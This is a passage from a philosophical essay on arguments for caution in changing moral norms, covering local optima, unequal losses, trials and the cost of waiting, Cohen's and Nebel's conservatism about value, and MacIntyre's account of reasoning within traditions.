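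Dependence of this kind makes local optima much more common. Suppose a society can have or lack each of ten norms, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. If each norm does the same amount of good or harm whatever the others are, only one combination is a local optimum. If instead the norms interact so strongly that the value of one combination cannot be predicted from the value of any other, each combination has a 1 in 11 chance of being better than all ten that differ from it by a single norm, so about 93 of the 1,024 are local optima.

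Real norms presumably fall somewhere between these extremes. But if a society tries changing its norms one at a time, and keeps the changes that help, it will eventually reach a combination that no single change can improve. This gives conservatives a respectable answer to the reversal test, because it would then be no coincidence that changing a current norm in either direction fails to improve things. The answer works only if the society has actually tried the alternatives.

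The answer also weakens the conservative case for gradual reform. A society can be stuck at a poor local optimum that small steps will not get it out of. Footbinding was one example, and the pledges that ended it changed two norms at once, one about daughters' feet and one about whom sons could marry. When norms depend on one another, a reformer has to say which of them should change together. Evidence for a combination is usually harder to get than evidence for a single change, because fewer societies will have tried it.

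## Unequal losses, irreversible change and gradual reform

A village can reasonably ask a reformer for more than an even chance of success if a failed reform would do more harm than a successful one would do good. Let *G* be the gain from success and *L* the loss from failure. The reform has a positive expected value only if its probability of success is greater than

L / (G + L).

If the possible gain and loss are equal, the threshold is 0.5. If the loss is twice the gain, it is 0.67. A village that demands a 0.8 probability of success is therefore assuming that the loss would be four times the gain. Conservatives need some reason to think that changes in inherited norms often risk losses this much larger than the possible gains.

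### Marquez on ignorance and endurance

Burns treats a 2016 paper by Marquez as a contemporary defence of the sceptical argument. Marquez had worked out much of the reasoning in earlier blog posts, including *On the idea of Tolerable Outcomes (Epistemic Arguments for Conservatism V)* (2010). He traces the argument to Plato's *Statesman*, in which a visitor from Elea argues that a city without true experts in government should keep strictly to its existing laws. The visitor assumes that these laws are flawed, but the city has survived under them, and its citizens cannot tell a real expert from a plausible fraud who offers to improve the laws.

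Marquez pictures the possible political systems as a landscape in which height represents how well a system works. There are many deep valleys, a few low hills and one high peak, and the ground keeps shifting. People standing on a low hill who cannot see the valleys have good reason to stay there unless the hill starts to sink. This argument assumes that people have very little idea which arrangement would be better, that some mistakes would be disastrous, and that the present arrangement has produced tolerable results in varied circumstances. It does not require anyone to know that the present arrangement caused those results.

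The argument depends most on its last premise. In *An Epistemic Argument for Conservativism*, a thread on an online philosophy forum, Kazuma (2017) summarises how the published paper supports this premise. Basic institutions last partly because people accept them, and people accept them partly because they avoid outcomes that people will not tolerate. What people find intolerable is somewhat connected to what really is intolerable. Endurance is therefore evidence that an institution has avoided such outcomes and may go on avoiding them. Another participant objected that slavery lasts as long as slaves are helpless to end it and their owners find it tolerable. This problem is as serious here as it was for pooled judgment.

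Marquez does allow people to replace a basic institution. According to passages quoted in a discussion between Agustino and others on the same forum, a critic has to show that an outcome is intolerable, even if the population disagrees, and that no change within the institution would fix it. She also has to show that some alternative would avoid the outcome while solving the same problems as the old institution. The last requirement is severe, because it is hard to show this about an arrangement that nobody has tried. But Marquez applies these tests only to basic institutions, and says that less basic ones may be much easier to change. The family is presumably basic, but a village's custom of keeping its youngest daughters at home is a rule within the family, so his argument gives the custom little protection.

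Conservatives also have difficulty deciding how much of the past to count. Marquez's example is American constitutional government. If conservatives count its whole record, they have over two centuries of evidence, but that record includes slavery and ethnic cleansing. If they discount the early years because the institutions have changed so much since, the record looks better but is shorter, so it gives them less reason for confidence about the future. Defenders of an old moral norm face the same choice, because they can't cite its great age as evidence while discounting most of its history.

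### Brennan and Hamlin on the shape of losses

Brennan and Hamlin (2004), in *Analytic Conservatism*, treat a bias in favour of the status quo as a key part of the conservative disposition, and ask when it would be desirable for many people to have it. According to Taylor (2013), in *Analytic radicalism*, their case rests on concave value functions, which make risk-neutral people behave as if they disliked risk. Their case does not depend on ignorance as deep as Marquez's argument assumes.

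A value function is concave if each further step away from the best point loses more value than the one before. In the earlier example about the strictness of promises, the town gained 25 units a year at a strictness of 5, 24 at 4 and 21 at 3. Suppose the town is at 4 and reformers aim for 5, but their reform is equally likely to land on 3 or on 7. The average result is 5, as they intended, but 3 and 7 are each worth only 21 units a year, so either way the town ends up 3 units a year worse off than before the reform.

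For this function, a reform whose average result is 5 has an expected value of

25 − variance,

where the variance measures how widely the possible results spread around the average. The town at 4 should attempt the reform only if the variance is below 1. A town at 1, where promises hardly bind at all, gets only 9 units a year and could accept a variance of up to 16. The argument therefore protects norms that are already fairly good. It gives little protection to bad ones, even if people are equally uncertain about the results of changing them.

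O'Hara (2014), in *Conservatism, Epistemology, Risk and Mind*, explains how Brennan and Hamlin use this idea to distinguish conservatives from people who want to realise an ideal. For a conservative, value falls gently as society departs from the ideal, but for an idealist it falls steeply at the first departure, so almost any actual society will seem unacceptable. An idealist who valued perfect strictness at 25 and everything else at 5 would gladly gamble the town's present position on a small chance of perfection.

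Neither shape fits every norm. A town where people sometimes break minor promises is nearly as good as one where they break slightly fewer. But an abolitionist could reasonably say that a law sparing slaves the worst beatings left most of the wrong in place. A conservative who calls that law nearly as good as abolition has made a moral judgment about slavery that uncertainty about the effects of reform does not support.

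### How a trial changes the calculation

Suppose a change in a norm would bring a gain of 10 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 20 with probability 0.4. Its expected value is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2,

so a society that has to choose at once between changing everywhere and changing nowhere should keep the norm. Now suppose that one village can try the change first. If it goes badly, the village stops and the total loss is only 4. If it goes well, everyone adopts it. The expected value becomes

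0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 4 = 4.4.

The trial doesn't make the change more likely to succeed, but it lets people stop it early. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Here it is 4.4, because the best decision without a trial was to do nothing, which is worth 0. Developers use the same reasoning when they release an AI system to a few users before everyone else.

Unequal losses therefore give conservatives a good argument against sudden general change, but a poor one against experiments. Marquez takes an example from Russell Hardin's book *How Do You Know?* about St Kilda, a remote Scottish island. Islanders apparently dressed the wound left by a newborn's umbilical cord with seabird oil and dung. In the mid-nineteenth century, eight in ten of their children died of tetanus. Marquez observes that, by the resilience argument, the islanders should have carried on, since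 a community losing so many children could hardly risk making things worse and had no reason to suspect the oil. But one family could have left the oil off one baby. This would have added little risk when so many babies were dying anyway, and the whole island could have learned a great deal from the result.

The calculation assumes that the trial's result is correct. Suppose it is correct only with probability *q*, and that people abandon a good change if the trial makes it look bad and suffer the full loss of 20 if the trial makes a bad one look good. The expected value is then 12.4*q* − 8. At *q* = 0.8 the trial is still worth 1.9, but below about 0.65 it is worse than doing nothing. A five-year trial is therefore of little use when harms take a generation to appear.

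It may also be impossible to stop a trial. A village that had spent five years letting its youngest daughters marry could hardly tell the next one to stay at home. Norms often depend on people taking them for granted, and a trial shows everyone that there is an alternative. If the old norm cannot return, the loss is no longer capped at 4. Conservatives are right to raise this concern before a trial begins, and reformers can sometimes address it by asking for volunteers or promising the old arrangement to anyone who still wants it.

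Taylor uses a similar cap on losses to reverse Brennan and Hamlin's conclusion. If people can move elsewhere when their institutions decline, they can lose only so much from a failed reform, and under some circumstances this justifies a radical disposition to reform. *Analytic conservatism and analytic radicalism* (Brooks, 2015) re-examines both arguments and identifies implicit assumptions in this literature. The assumption that people can leave is a very large one for moral norms. A young couple who dislike their town's new attitude to promises can move, but an old man whose children no longer feel obliged to visit him probably can't, and moving wouldn't restore their sense of obligation.

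### When small steps fail

Gradual reform, in which a society changes one norm at a time, differs from a trial. It can go wrong when norms work only as a set. For example, a country that moved lorries to the other side of the road before cars would cause head-on collisions.

In the earlier example of two norms about promises, making both changes raised the town's yearly gain from 6 units to 8, but strictness alone cut it to 2 and carefulness alone cut it to 3. Suppose the town starts with carefulness and spends three years at the halfway stage. It loses 9 units over that time, and after making both changes it needs four and a half years to recover them. If it started with strictness instead, it would lose 12 units and need six years to recover them.

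The town might never get that far. If it evaluates the first step before taking the next, as O'Hara recommends, it will find that things have got worse and go back. An accurate evaluation of the half-measure would then lead it to reject a good reform.

The economist Ferguson (2017) uses simple game theory to analyse radical reform, describing it as displacing social equilibria and reorienting the mechanisms of coordination and enforcement beneath them. A reform that alters only one of these mechanisms may leave the others working against it. For instance, a village could pay for carers so that daughters are free to marry, while neighbours go on shaming any family that uses one. The village would then be paying for carers while most of the unhappiness caused by the old arrangement continued.

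Gradual change can also do harm even when every step looks safe. Marquez argues that if people cannot predict the effects of one large change, they cannot predict how many small ones will interact either. Ten small changes contain 45 pairs that could affect each other, and testing each change separately does not show how the pairs interact. A town might accept that children can live far from their parents, then that they need not visit weekly, then that they need not help with money. The first change does little harm because the children still visit, and the second does little because they still help with money, but after the third an old person has neither regular visits nor financial help.

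Gradualism therefore needs something that removes harmful small changes before they accumulate, as bankruptcy removes bad firms. Marquez doubts that societies generally have such a mechanism. He points out that Plato and Aristotle were willing to recommend large changes to a city if the person making them understood them, and worried more about small, unplanned changes.

These problems are a reason to limit how many people a reform affects at first, more than how many norms it changes. One village can adopt all the changes while neighbouring villages watch. The pledges against footbinding worked in much this way. Critics who call a reform too sweeping should say whether they mean it changes too much or reaches too many people, because a local trial answers only the second complaint.

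### The cost of waiting

The calculation for the trial left out the harm that the existing norm does while people wait, which the stopping rule for Chesterton's fence included. In April 1963, eight white clergymen called the demonstrations against racial segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, unwise and badly timed. Martin Luther King, who had been jailed for his part in them, replied in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* that Black Americans had heard the word "wait" for years and that it had almost always meant never. He wrote that he had yet to see a campaign that seemed well timed to people who had not suffered from segregation. He also rejected the idea that time would cure the injustice by itself.

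His reply affects the calculation in several ways. The simplest is that the existing norm does harm every year it stays. Suppose the figures of +10 and −20 exclude this harm, and that people care about the next twenty years. Changing at once prevents all twenty years of harm. A three-year trial prevents only seventeen, and only if the change succeeds. The expected values, relative to keeping the norm, are as follows.

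| Yearly harm from the existing norm | Change everywhere at once | Three-year trial first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.50 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.75 | 13.0 | 12.1 |
| 1.00 | 18.0 | 14.6 |

Keeping the norm is the worst choice in every row except the first. A trial is best while the yearly harm is small, but immediate change is better once the harm exceeds about 0.65 units a year. At 1 unit a year, even a failed change is no worse than keeping the norm, because twenty years of harm from the norm would equal the loss of 20 from a failed change. Longer trials are harder to justify, and at a yearly harm of 0.5, a trial that lasts more than eight years is worth less than changing at once.

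King had also seen an agreement to wait fail. Birmingham's shopkeepers had promised to take down their humiliating racial signs, and local Black leaders had suspended demonstrations in return. A few signs came down briefly, and the rest stayed up. Waiting has option value only if somebody uses the time to learn and then acts on what they learn. With a yearly harm of 0.5, the trial in the table is worth 9.5 if the authorities are certain to adopt a successful change. If there is only an even chance that they will, it is worth about 4, half as much as immediate change. There was also little left to learn in Birmingham, since shops in many other American cities had long managed without such signs.

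Marquez recognises that inaction harms particular people, such as the unemployed when a government decides to wait out a recession. He compares doing nothing with ignoring a doctor's advice, which is sensible when medical knowledge is poor, mistaken treatment is dangerous, and most illnesses go away by themselves. The last condition did not hold for segregation, which was not going away by itself.

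A better conservative reply than asking for more time is that failed reforms have victims too, and they are harder to identify beforehand. The daughter who wants to marry can speak at the village meeting, but nobody knows yet which old woman will fall at night with no one in the house. Conservatives can also offer immediate relief without general change. The village could free any daughter who asks, pay for a carer from common funds, and leave other families as they are while it watches the results. O'Hara accepts that doing nothing carries risks, and cites T. S. Eliot's remark that people need strength to make a decision as well as to defer one. A conservative might even claim King as an ally, because King appealed to the American Constitution and Christian teaching and asked his country to honour commitments it had already made.

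This reply is convincing when the harm is moderate, relief is available and the danger of reform is specific enough to describe. It fails when the harm comes from the rule itself. Nobody could have exempted the Black citizens of Birmingham from segregation and left segregation in place. It is also weak when defenders weigh a known, continuing injury against a disaster that they can only say is possible. O'Hara keeps the burden of proof on the innovator even where the status quo is terrible. That is reasonable if the innovator only has to make a case first. But if the innovator must rule out every worse outcome before anything changes, the people already suffering will wait for ever, because nobody can do that.

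## Valuing a practice because it already exists

Most of the arguments for caution depend on uncertainty. If a village could foresee exactly how a reform would turn out, it would have little use for trials or stopping rules. The argument from existing value would still apply, because it gives people a reason to keep a good thing even when they are certain its replacement would be better.

The best-known version of this argument is in *Rescuing conservatism*, by the Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011). He imagined someone who happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to make a somewhat better one. Cohen thought this person mistreats the first statue by valuing it only as a container for beauty, when the statue itself was worth caring about.

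Cohen did not think that this reason always outweighs others. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, a blog post about an early version of the essay, quotes Cohen's refusal to say how much it should count against conflicting truths. Harry also describes him as a Marxist who endorsed conservatism while remaining a socialist.

### Two ways of valuing, and the given

Cohen described two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value it has. In particular valuing, a person values something as the particular valuable thing it is. A tourist with no connection to a cathedral can value it in this way and object to its demolition. In personal valuing, a person values something because of its special relation to them. Cohen was attached to a pencil eraser that he did not think especially valuable.

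His third idea, which he discussed more briefly, is that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything to their own purposes. He called an "attitude of universal mastery over everything" repugnant and, at its extreme, insane. One of his examples is a man who gradually replaces his flesh with artificial parts.

### When a bias towards what exists is rational

Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argues from Cohen's principle that status quo bias is sometimes fully rational. Psychologists usually treat the bias as a mistake, but Nebel uses the term more neutrally, for any tendency to prefer an option because it is the existing one. For example, in the Book of Job, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Job has reason to wish he had kept the first ones, however good the others are.

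The principle also offers an answer to the reversal test. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can say that either change would damage a valuable existing way of life, without claiming that the present level is best. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of greater intelligence may matter more.

On this view, what people have reason to prefer depends on where they start. If two towns have different but equally good funeral customs, the residents of each can rationally prefer their own, though they would have preferred the other if they had started with it. Nebel argues that this need not be inconsistent, because both groups are comparing the alternatives with what they already have.

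Not everything that exists has this kind of value. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without cost or confusion. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left. Some features of moral norms are probably similar. If a town excuses a broken promise whenever keeping it would cost more than a day's wages, nobody has reason to cherish that exact threshold. But people might well cherish a local habit of sealing promises with a handshake in front of the neighbours.

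Existing value can justify asking somewhat more of a reformer. Suppose a successful reform would gain 10 units and a failed one would lose 10. Either way, the village gives up an existing practice, and keeping that practice is worth *k* units in itself. The reform is then worth attempting only if its probability of success is greater than

(10 + k) / 20.

If *k* is 1, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.55. To justify a threshold of 0.8, *k* would have to be 6, more than half the gain from a successful reform. Because *k* measures what people lose by giving the practice up and is not evidence about how well it works, including it does not count the norm's age twice. But nobody can measure *k*, and Nebel warns that people may give the principle too much weight and use it to rationalise their preferences.

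### Three explanations

Cohen's examples leave open why people have a reason to preserve things. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, compares three explanations.

Cohen's own view, existential conservatism, is that people have reason to preserve any existing thing that is valuable for more than its usefulness, even if they could replace it with something of equal or greater value. Nebel agrees that people should care about valuable things and not just about the value in them, but he denies that Cohen's conclusion follows. Suppose a collector values a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and loses it while acquiring another of Diana's dresses that she values in the same way. She never treated the first dress as a mere means, but it isn't obvious that she has much to regret.

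Nebel also thinks that existential conservatism protects too much. Nobody has reason to make a sandcastle last for ever, or to refuse a slightly more pleasant sensation out of loyalty to the present one. In other cases, the view protects the wrong thing. Nebel imagines that All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples, starts hosting kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock record label. If the college could reverse these changes at once, existential conservatism would give it no reason to restore the old version, and some reason to keep the new one if that had some value.

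Attitudinal conservatism comes from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. He holds that valuing something partly means seeing oneself as having reasons to cherish and preserve it. If the thing is worth valuing, those reasons are real. Valuing also involves attachment, and Scheffler thinks people can't be attached to things that have never existed. People therefore have a reason to keep what they value, and no matching reason to create its replacement. This account covers the All Souls case, since nobody would yet be attached to the record label.

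Nebel mainly objects that this view leaves too much out. A person who does not value opera still has some reason not to let it die out, and there is reason to spare a great work of art that nobody appreciates. If attachment requires acquaintance, it is also hard to explain how people can value parts of their heritage that disappeared before they were born.

Nebel's own proposal, object-affecting conservatism, is that people have reason to preserve a thing if it is worth caring about for its own sake and survival is good for it. Ending a friendship, for example, is bad for the friendship. There is no equal reason to create a replacement, because a thing that never exists is not worse off for that. The proposal gives no reason to preserve the Nazi Party, which might have benefited from surviving but was not worth caring about. Nebel admits that philosophers disagree about whether anything can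 be good or bad for things other than sentient beings, so it is uncertain how much his proposal covers.

*Warrants to conserve* (2021) offers the simpler explanation that certain qualities of a thing directly warrant conserving it. If so, the case for conserving it does not depend on defending status quo bias.

### Whether the examples support Cohen

Much of the appeal of Cohen's view comes from his examples, which may support it less than he thought. O'Brien (2021), in *Conservatism Reconsidered*, argues that people's judgments about these cases do not favour Cohen's thesis over standard theories of value. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, shows how consequentialists, who judge actions by the value of their results, can explain many of the cases. They can say that an old statue is valuable partly because of its history, which a new statue would lack.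 The new statue may therefore not be more valuable, and someone who only wanted to maximise value might also keep the old one.

O'Brien then offers a case, Mirrored Histories, that he thinks does support the thesis for people who share Cohen's attitude. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed until a certain moment, when it ceases to exist. In the other, the same thing comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. Time has no beginning or end, so the thing exists for an endless period in both histories, but it is destroyed only in the first. O'Brien also supposes that the thing exists throughout the chooser's life in either case, so a wish to have it around cannot affect the choice. Anyone who still prefers the second history seems to object to the loss of an existing thing as such.

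In *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, Quigley (2024) accepts that the case may isolate such a preference but doubts that it explains how people ordinarily behave. Cohen thought that every sane person is conservative to some degree, but a person could be indifferent between the two histories without giving anyone reason to doubt their sanity.

Quigley explains the ordinary preference for what already exists by attachment. People grow attached to what they live with, and losing it hurts. Attachment depends on familiarity, which builds up through time and attention and outlasts the thing itself. A woman may want her demolished childhood home back, and want it less as she settles somewhere else. People can even be attached to something that has never existed. Someone who has spent years designing her dream home has reason to prefer that house to a slightly better one she has never thought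 about. Unlike Scheffler's account, Quigley's also covers things of no special value, such as Cohen's eraser.

People could perhaps train themselves to form weaker attachments, and Quigley uses Cohen's idea of accepting the given to explain why they shouldn't. A wife who keeps comparing her husband with the men she might still meet will probably be less content than one who accepts him as he is, and much of the benefit of acceptance comes from not comparing at all. On this account, a person who wants everyone's life to go as well as possible can still be somewhat conservative, because breaking an attachment does harm that must be weighed against the benefits of a change.

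### From objects to norms

Nebel includes practices and traditions among the things Cohen's principle covers. Suppose that when somebody dies in a village, each household in turn cooks for the bereaved family. A charity offers to deliver better meals for free. The village should accept if the custom is only a way of feeding people, but cooking is also how the neighbours show their concern, and they may value doing it for its own sake. If they do, they have a reason to decline, even if the charity's arrangement would be slightly better overall.

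Scheffler's account of valuing helps explain how such a tradition can give people reasons. Neighbours who value the custom treat a death as a reason to start cooking, without first working out whether a meal is the most useful thing they could bring. If the tradition is worth valuing, they are right to treat a death that way. A newcomer may see that the custom is good without caring about it, just as a person who dislikes opera can see that an opera house is valuable. The newcomer has less reason to take part than the neighbours do.

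The comparison with statues becomes difficult here, because a collector can keep a statue without asking much of anyone else, while people keep a norm alive by following it and blaming those who don't. One man's love of the custom is a good reason for him to cook, but a much weaker reason for his neighbour, who works nights and finds the duty exhausting. She should give some weight to how much losing the custom would hurt him, but he should also consider how hard the duty is for her.

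Traditions also change as people hand them down, whereas the owner of a statue normally tries to keep it as it is. The villagers' great-grandparents may have brought bread and sat up all night with the body. A villager who insists that every household must cook exactly as it does now is treating the custom like a statue. A reason to preserve a tradition is therefore often compatible with reforming it.

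The argument also doesn't permanently favour old norms over new ones. Suppose the village accepts the charity's offer, and the volunteers who bring the food start staying to talk. Existential conservatism would give people some reason to keep this arrangement as soon as it had value of its own. Cohen accepted that his view favours a new thing over the restoration of an old one, though he thought this a shortcoming. On Quigley's account, people who miss the old custom have a reason to bring it back, but the reason weakens as they get used to the new arrangement. A reactionary can appeal to lost attachments for a while, but eventually people's attachment to the new arrangement will be a reason against restoring the old one.

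### When the custom is unjust

Cohen's principle applies only to what has value, so it gives no reason to preserve an injustice. Many arrangements contain both value and injustice, as in Cohen's example of ancient Egypt, which had the pyramids and slavery. Nebel thinks that avoiding injustice and harm usually matters more than preserving something valuable, although people who do the right thing may still have reason to regret what they lose.

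The pyramids are an easy case because people can keep them without keeping slaves. A custom lasts only while people practise it, so its burdens fall on new people in every generation. The custom that keeps youngest daughters unmarried may produce an unusual closeness between a parent and the child who stays. The village can try to preserve that closeness while letting the daughter marry. If some of the closeness depends on the rule, the village will lose something of value by abolishing it, but it would be unreasonable to make another daughter give up marriage to preserve that closeness.

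Some daughters may say they value the custom. The economist Amartya Sen observed that people living in subjection can come to want only what they are likely to get. Nebel replies that a dominated housewife has reason to want not to be dominated, whatever she has learned to prefer. Scheffler's account has a similar limit, because it covers only things worth valuing. The attachment account has more difficulty here, because a father's distress at losing the custom is real even if the custom is unjust. Quigley says that whether an attachment is justified depends heavily on the value of its object. The father's distress is a poor reason to keep his daughter at home, though it is a reason to make sure somebody visits him.

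Philosophers disagree about whether accepting the given has political consequences. In *Existential Conservatism*, McPherson argues that people should appreciate the given world whatever their politics, but he thinks this attitude conflicts with Cohen's luck egalitarianism, roughly the view that nobody should be worse off than others through bad luck. Smyth (2024), discussing McPherson's book *The Virtues of Limits*, finds two versions of the attitude in McPherson's work and argues that neither supports his moral and political programme. In Smyth's view, the programme comes from a particular set of values instead. Cohen's principle has a similar limit in disputes about norms. The villagers could all accept it and be no closer to agreeing on whether the youngest daughter's duty is a valuable tradition or an injustice.

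## Moral reasoning inside a tradition

To decide whether the youngest daughter's duty is unjust, the villagers need a standard of justice. The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025) argued that people can get such standards only from a particular tradition of thinking about how to live. On his view, someone who claims to judge the village from outside every tradition is relying on one without noticing. If he is right, people who discarded all their inherited standards at once would have none left for choosing better ones.

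This claim is about how people reason, unlike the judge Patrick Devlin's claim that a society needs a shared morality to survive. MacIntyre came to it from the left. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*, he began as a Marxist looking for rational grounds to condemn Stalinism. He later turned to Aristotle, and from 1984 he called himself a Thomist, a follower of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas.

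### Fragments of older moralities

*The Achievement of Alasdair MacIntyre* (Oakes, 1996) retells the imaginary catastrophe that opens MacIntyre's best-known book, *After Virtue* (1981). The public blames scientists for a series of disasters, wrecks their laboratories and burns their books. Generations later, people try to revive science from torn pages and half-remembered theories. They use words such as "mass" correctly enough to hold a conversation, but nobody knows the theories that gave them meaning. MacIntyre suggests that modern moral language is in much the same condition.

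In MacIntyre's account, the lost theory had three parts: people as they happen to be, people as they could be if they fulfilled their nature, and the moral rules that would take them from the first condition to the second. Eighteenth-century philosophers mostly gave up the idea that human beings have a natural purpose but kept the rules. Kant and Mill both thought people should keep their promises, and each had to find a new reason why. MacIntyre argues that all such attempts failed. He compares modern Europeans to the Polynesians who told visiting explorers that certain acts were taboo but could not say what "taboo" meant.

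One result is debates that nobody can settle. *Review of After Virtue (3rd edition) by Alasdair MacIntyre* gives the example of two American philosophers, John Rawls, who bases justice on what people need, and Robert Nozick, who bases it on what they have acquired fairly. Each reasons well from his own starting point, but neither can show the other that his starting point is right. MacIntyre thinks that people in this position use moral language mainly to get others to do what they want, while seeming to appeal to an impersonal standard.

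MacIntyre's diagnosis is more plausible for some disputes than for others. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum replied that people have always disagreed about morality, so there was never an age of agreement to lose. Modern societies have also settled some major moral questions. Hardly anyone now defends slavery, torture or genocide in public, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Communitarianism* observes. MacIntyre could answer that people who condemn slavery still disagree about why it is wrong. But then his complaint is about how moral norms are justified, and a norm can evidently be secure while philosophers argue over its justification.

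### Practices, lives and traditions

MacIntyre proposes to recover an older way of thinking centered on virtue. He begins with "practices", which are complex cooperative activities such as chess, farming, medicine and the making of family life. A practice has internal goods, which people can get only by taking part in it and trying to do it well. It can also bring external goods such as money and prestige, which people can get in many other ways.

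MacIntyre illustrates the difference with a child who learns chess because an adult rewards him with sweets. While the child cares only about the sweets, he has good reason to cheat if he can get away with it. Once he wants to be good at chess, cheating gets him nothing he wants. Similarly, a son who visits his father only to stay in the will has a reason to pretend he enjoys the visits, but he loses that reason if he comes to value them. MacIntyre first defines a virtue as a quality that people need in order to gain the goods internal to practices. Honesty is one such quality. Another is the patience to be a beginner, because beginners have to accept a practice's standards before they can judge them, much as Oakeshott's cook had to work in a kitchen.

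This definition of virtue is incomplete, since someone could be a superb surgeon and neglect their family. MacIntyre therefore adds that virtues help people work out what is good in their lives as a whole, and that they sustain the traditions from which people's practices and ideas of a good life come. People begin this search as somebody's daughter or as citizens of some country, with obligations they did not choose. MacIntyre's examples of people who deny this include a young German who thinks that being born after 1945 frees him from any special relation to his Jewish contemporaries.

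MacIntyre defines a tradition as an argument carried on over generations about the goods that give the tradition its point. This definition separates him from Burke, at least as he understood Burke. *After Virtue* criticizes conservative writers for contrasting tradition with reason and stability with conflict, and says that a tradition which becomes "Burkean" is "dying or dead". McPherson, in *After Virtue and Conservatism*, calls this a caricature, since Burke accepted reform and defended rival political parties. McPherson is right about Burke, but MacIntyre's criticism does apply to anyone who treats centuries of unquestioning obedience as a point in a practice's favor. On MacIntyre's account, a village that had never argued about the daughters' duty would have very little reason to trust it.

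### How a tradition fails by its own standards

In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), MacIntyre argues that standards of moral reasoning belong to particular traditions and develop within them, a view called tradition-constituted rationality. He examines four traditions, which Lutz (2019) lists in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions* as the Aristotelian, the Augustinian, a Scottish blend of Calvinism and Aristotle, and liberalism. Liberals set out to replace tradition with principles that any rational person would accept. MacIntyre says that because they never agreed on those principles, liberalism became another tradition, with its own heroes and unfinished arguments.

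If every standard belongs to a tradition, it is hard to see how anyone could find out that a tradition is wrong. MacIntyre's answer is the epistemological crisis, in which people discover that their usual way of understanding something has failed. The first example in his 1977 essay *Epistemological crises, dramatic narrative, and the philosophy of science* is a man who believes his employers and colleagues value him highly and is suddenly fired. He has to revise more than that one belief, because he no longer knows how far to trust his judgment of people. He will trust it again only when he can explain how he came to be so badly mistaken.

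A whole tradition can face the same kind of crisis. According to Lutz, MacIntyre sets three conditions for resolving one. People must solve the problem that caused the crisis and explain why their earlier beliefs left them open to that problem. They must also show how the solution and the explanation fit into the longer story of their tradition, so that it is recognisably the same tradition afterwards.

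The custom of the youngest daughter could go through these stages. Suppose the villagers defend it by saying that good parents want all their children settled and that grateful children make sure their parents are comfortable. Over the years they notice that the daughters who stay grow bitter and that their parents spend their old age worrying about them. The elders preach gratitude and then try giving the daughters a larger share of the inheritance, but neither helps. The custom now fails by the standards the villagers themselves used to defend it.

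A reformer then suggests that the children take turns, which could solve the problem. She explains the old mistake by showing that the custom began as a way of coping with poverty, and that later generations confused it with the duty to care for parents. Her proposal keeps that duty, which the villagers regard as the custom's purpose, so they can accept the change without giving up any of their reasons for the old custom.

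Sometimes nobody inside a tradition can solve a problem it faces. The adherents may then find that people in a rival tradition can solve it and can also explain why the adherents could not. *MacIntyre Narrative Rationality and Faith* (2001) points out that changing traditions in such a case is a rational move towards understanding. MacIntyre modelled this idea on the history of science. Thomas Kuhn had compared scientific revolutions to religious conversions, but MacIntyre preferred Imre Lakatos's view that a new theory should be accepted if it explains both the success and the failure of the old one.

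MacIntyre also warned against feeling too relieved when a crisis ends. Jane Austen's Emma finds that she has misread everyone around her, learns the truth from Mr Knightley, and is certain again. Hamlet never reaches a final account of events at Elsinore. MacIntyre thought philosophers had usually behaved like Emma and would do better to imitate Hamlet, because the new explanation may fail too.

### Aquinas at Paris

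MacIntyre's main example comes from the thirteenth century, when scholars at the University of Paris were reading newly translated works of Aristotle alongside a theology that came largely from Augustine. The two traditions disagreed about how the mind knows things and what human beings need in order to be good. MacIntyre argues that each also had a problem it could not solve alone. Augustinians had a powerful account of sin but struggled to explain ordinary knowledge of the natural world, which Aristotelians could explain well. Aristotelians had no good explanation of why people see clearly what is good and still choose evil, which Augustine saw as the most common failing of the human will.

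Aquinas had learned to think in both the Aristotelian and Augustinian traditions. He used Aristotle's account of knowledge and practical reasoning, and he took from Augustine the idea that the will itself is defective. He also argued that Aristotle's account of happiness was incomplete by its own standard. Aristotle had said that the highest good must lack nothing, yet any happiness available in this life can be lost. Aquinas concluded that people's final good lies beyond this life. An Aristotelian could therefore see what Aristotle's account lacked, and an Augustinian could accept Aristotle's science while still believing that people depend on God.

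This change was deep because it altered what Christian scholars thought knowledge was. It met all three of MacIntyre's conditions but did not prevail. According to Lutz, condemnations at Paris and Oxford in 1277 made Aquinas's work dangerous to teach, so his critic Duns Scotus and then William of Ockham set the questions for later generations. On this view, scholars harmed the tradition through changes they thought were improvements. When Pope Leo XIII called for a revival of Thomism in 1879, few Catholic professors had studied Aquinas directly, and too many of their students never read beyond the textbooks.

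MacIntyre's theory therefore does not support the idea that the views that last are the better ones. The example is also open to dispute, because MacIntyre was a Thomist and a follower of Scotus would tell the story differently, perhaps with Scotus solving the problems that Aquinas had left. The three conditions do not settle which history is right, because each side will judge for itself whether an explanation is adequate.

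### The terms for moral change

On this account, a reformer has to identify a failure that the people she addresses can recognise. Suppose she instead tells the villagers that adults have only the obligations they have chosen. That principle may be correct, but they have no reason to believe it, and it implies that their grandparents were wrong about nearly everything, which she cannot explain. MacIntyre would not call them irrational for refusing unless they admitted that the custom had failed and saw that the reformer could explain the failure.

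These terms limit the reasons for a change but not its speed. A village could meet them within a few years, and another could fail them by drifting away from caring for its old people over a century without anyone arguing for it. MacIntyre's argument therefore supports moral stability less than most of the others do. Aristotle's supports it a little more. Nussbaum's *Recoiling from Reason*, a critical review of *Whose Justice?*, starts from Aristotle's conclusion in the *Politics* that changing traditional laws should be possible but not too easy. He reasoned that people obey laws largely out of habit, and that frequent changes weaken the habit.

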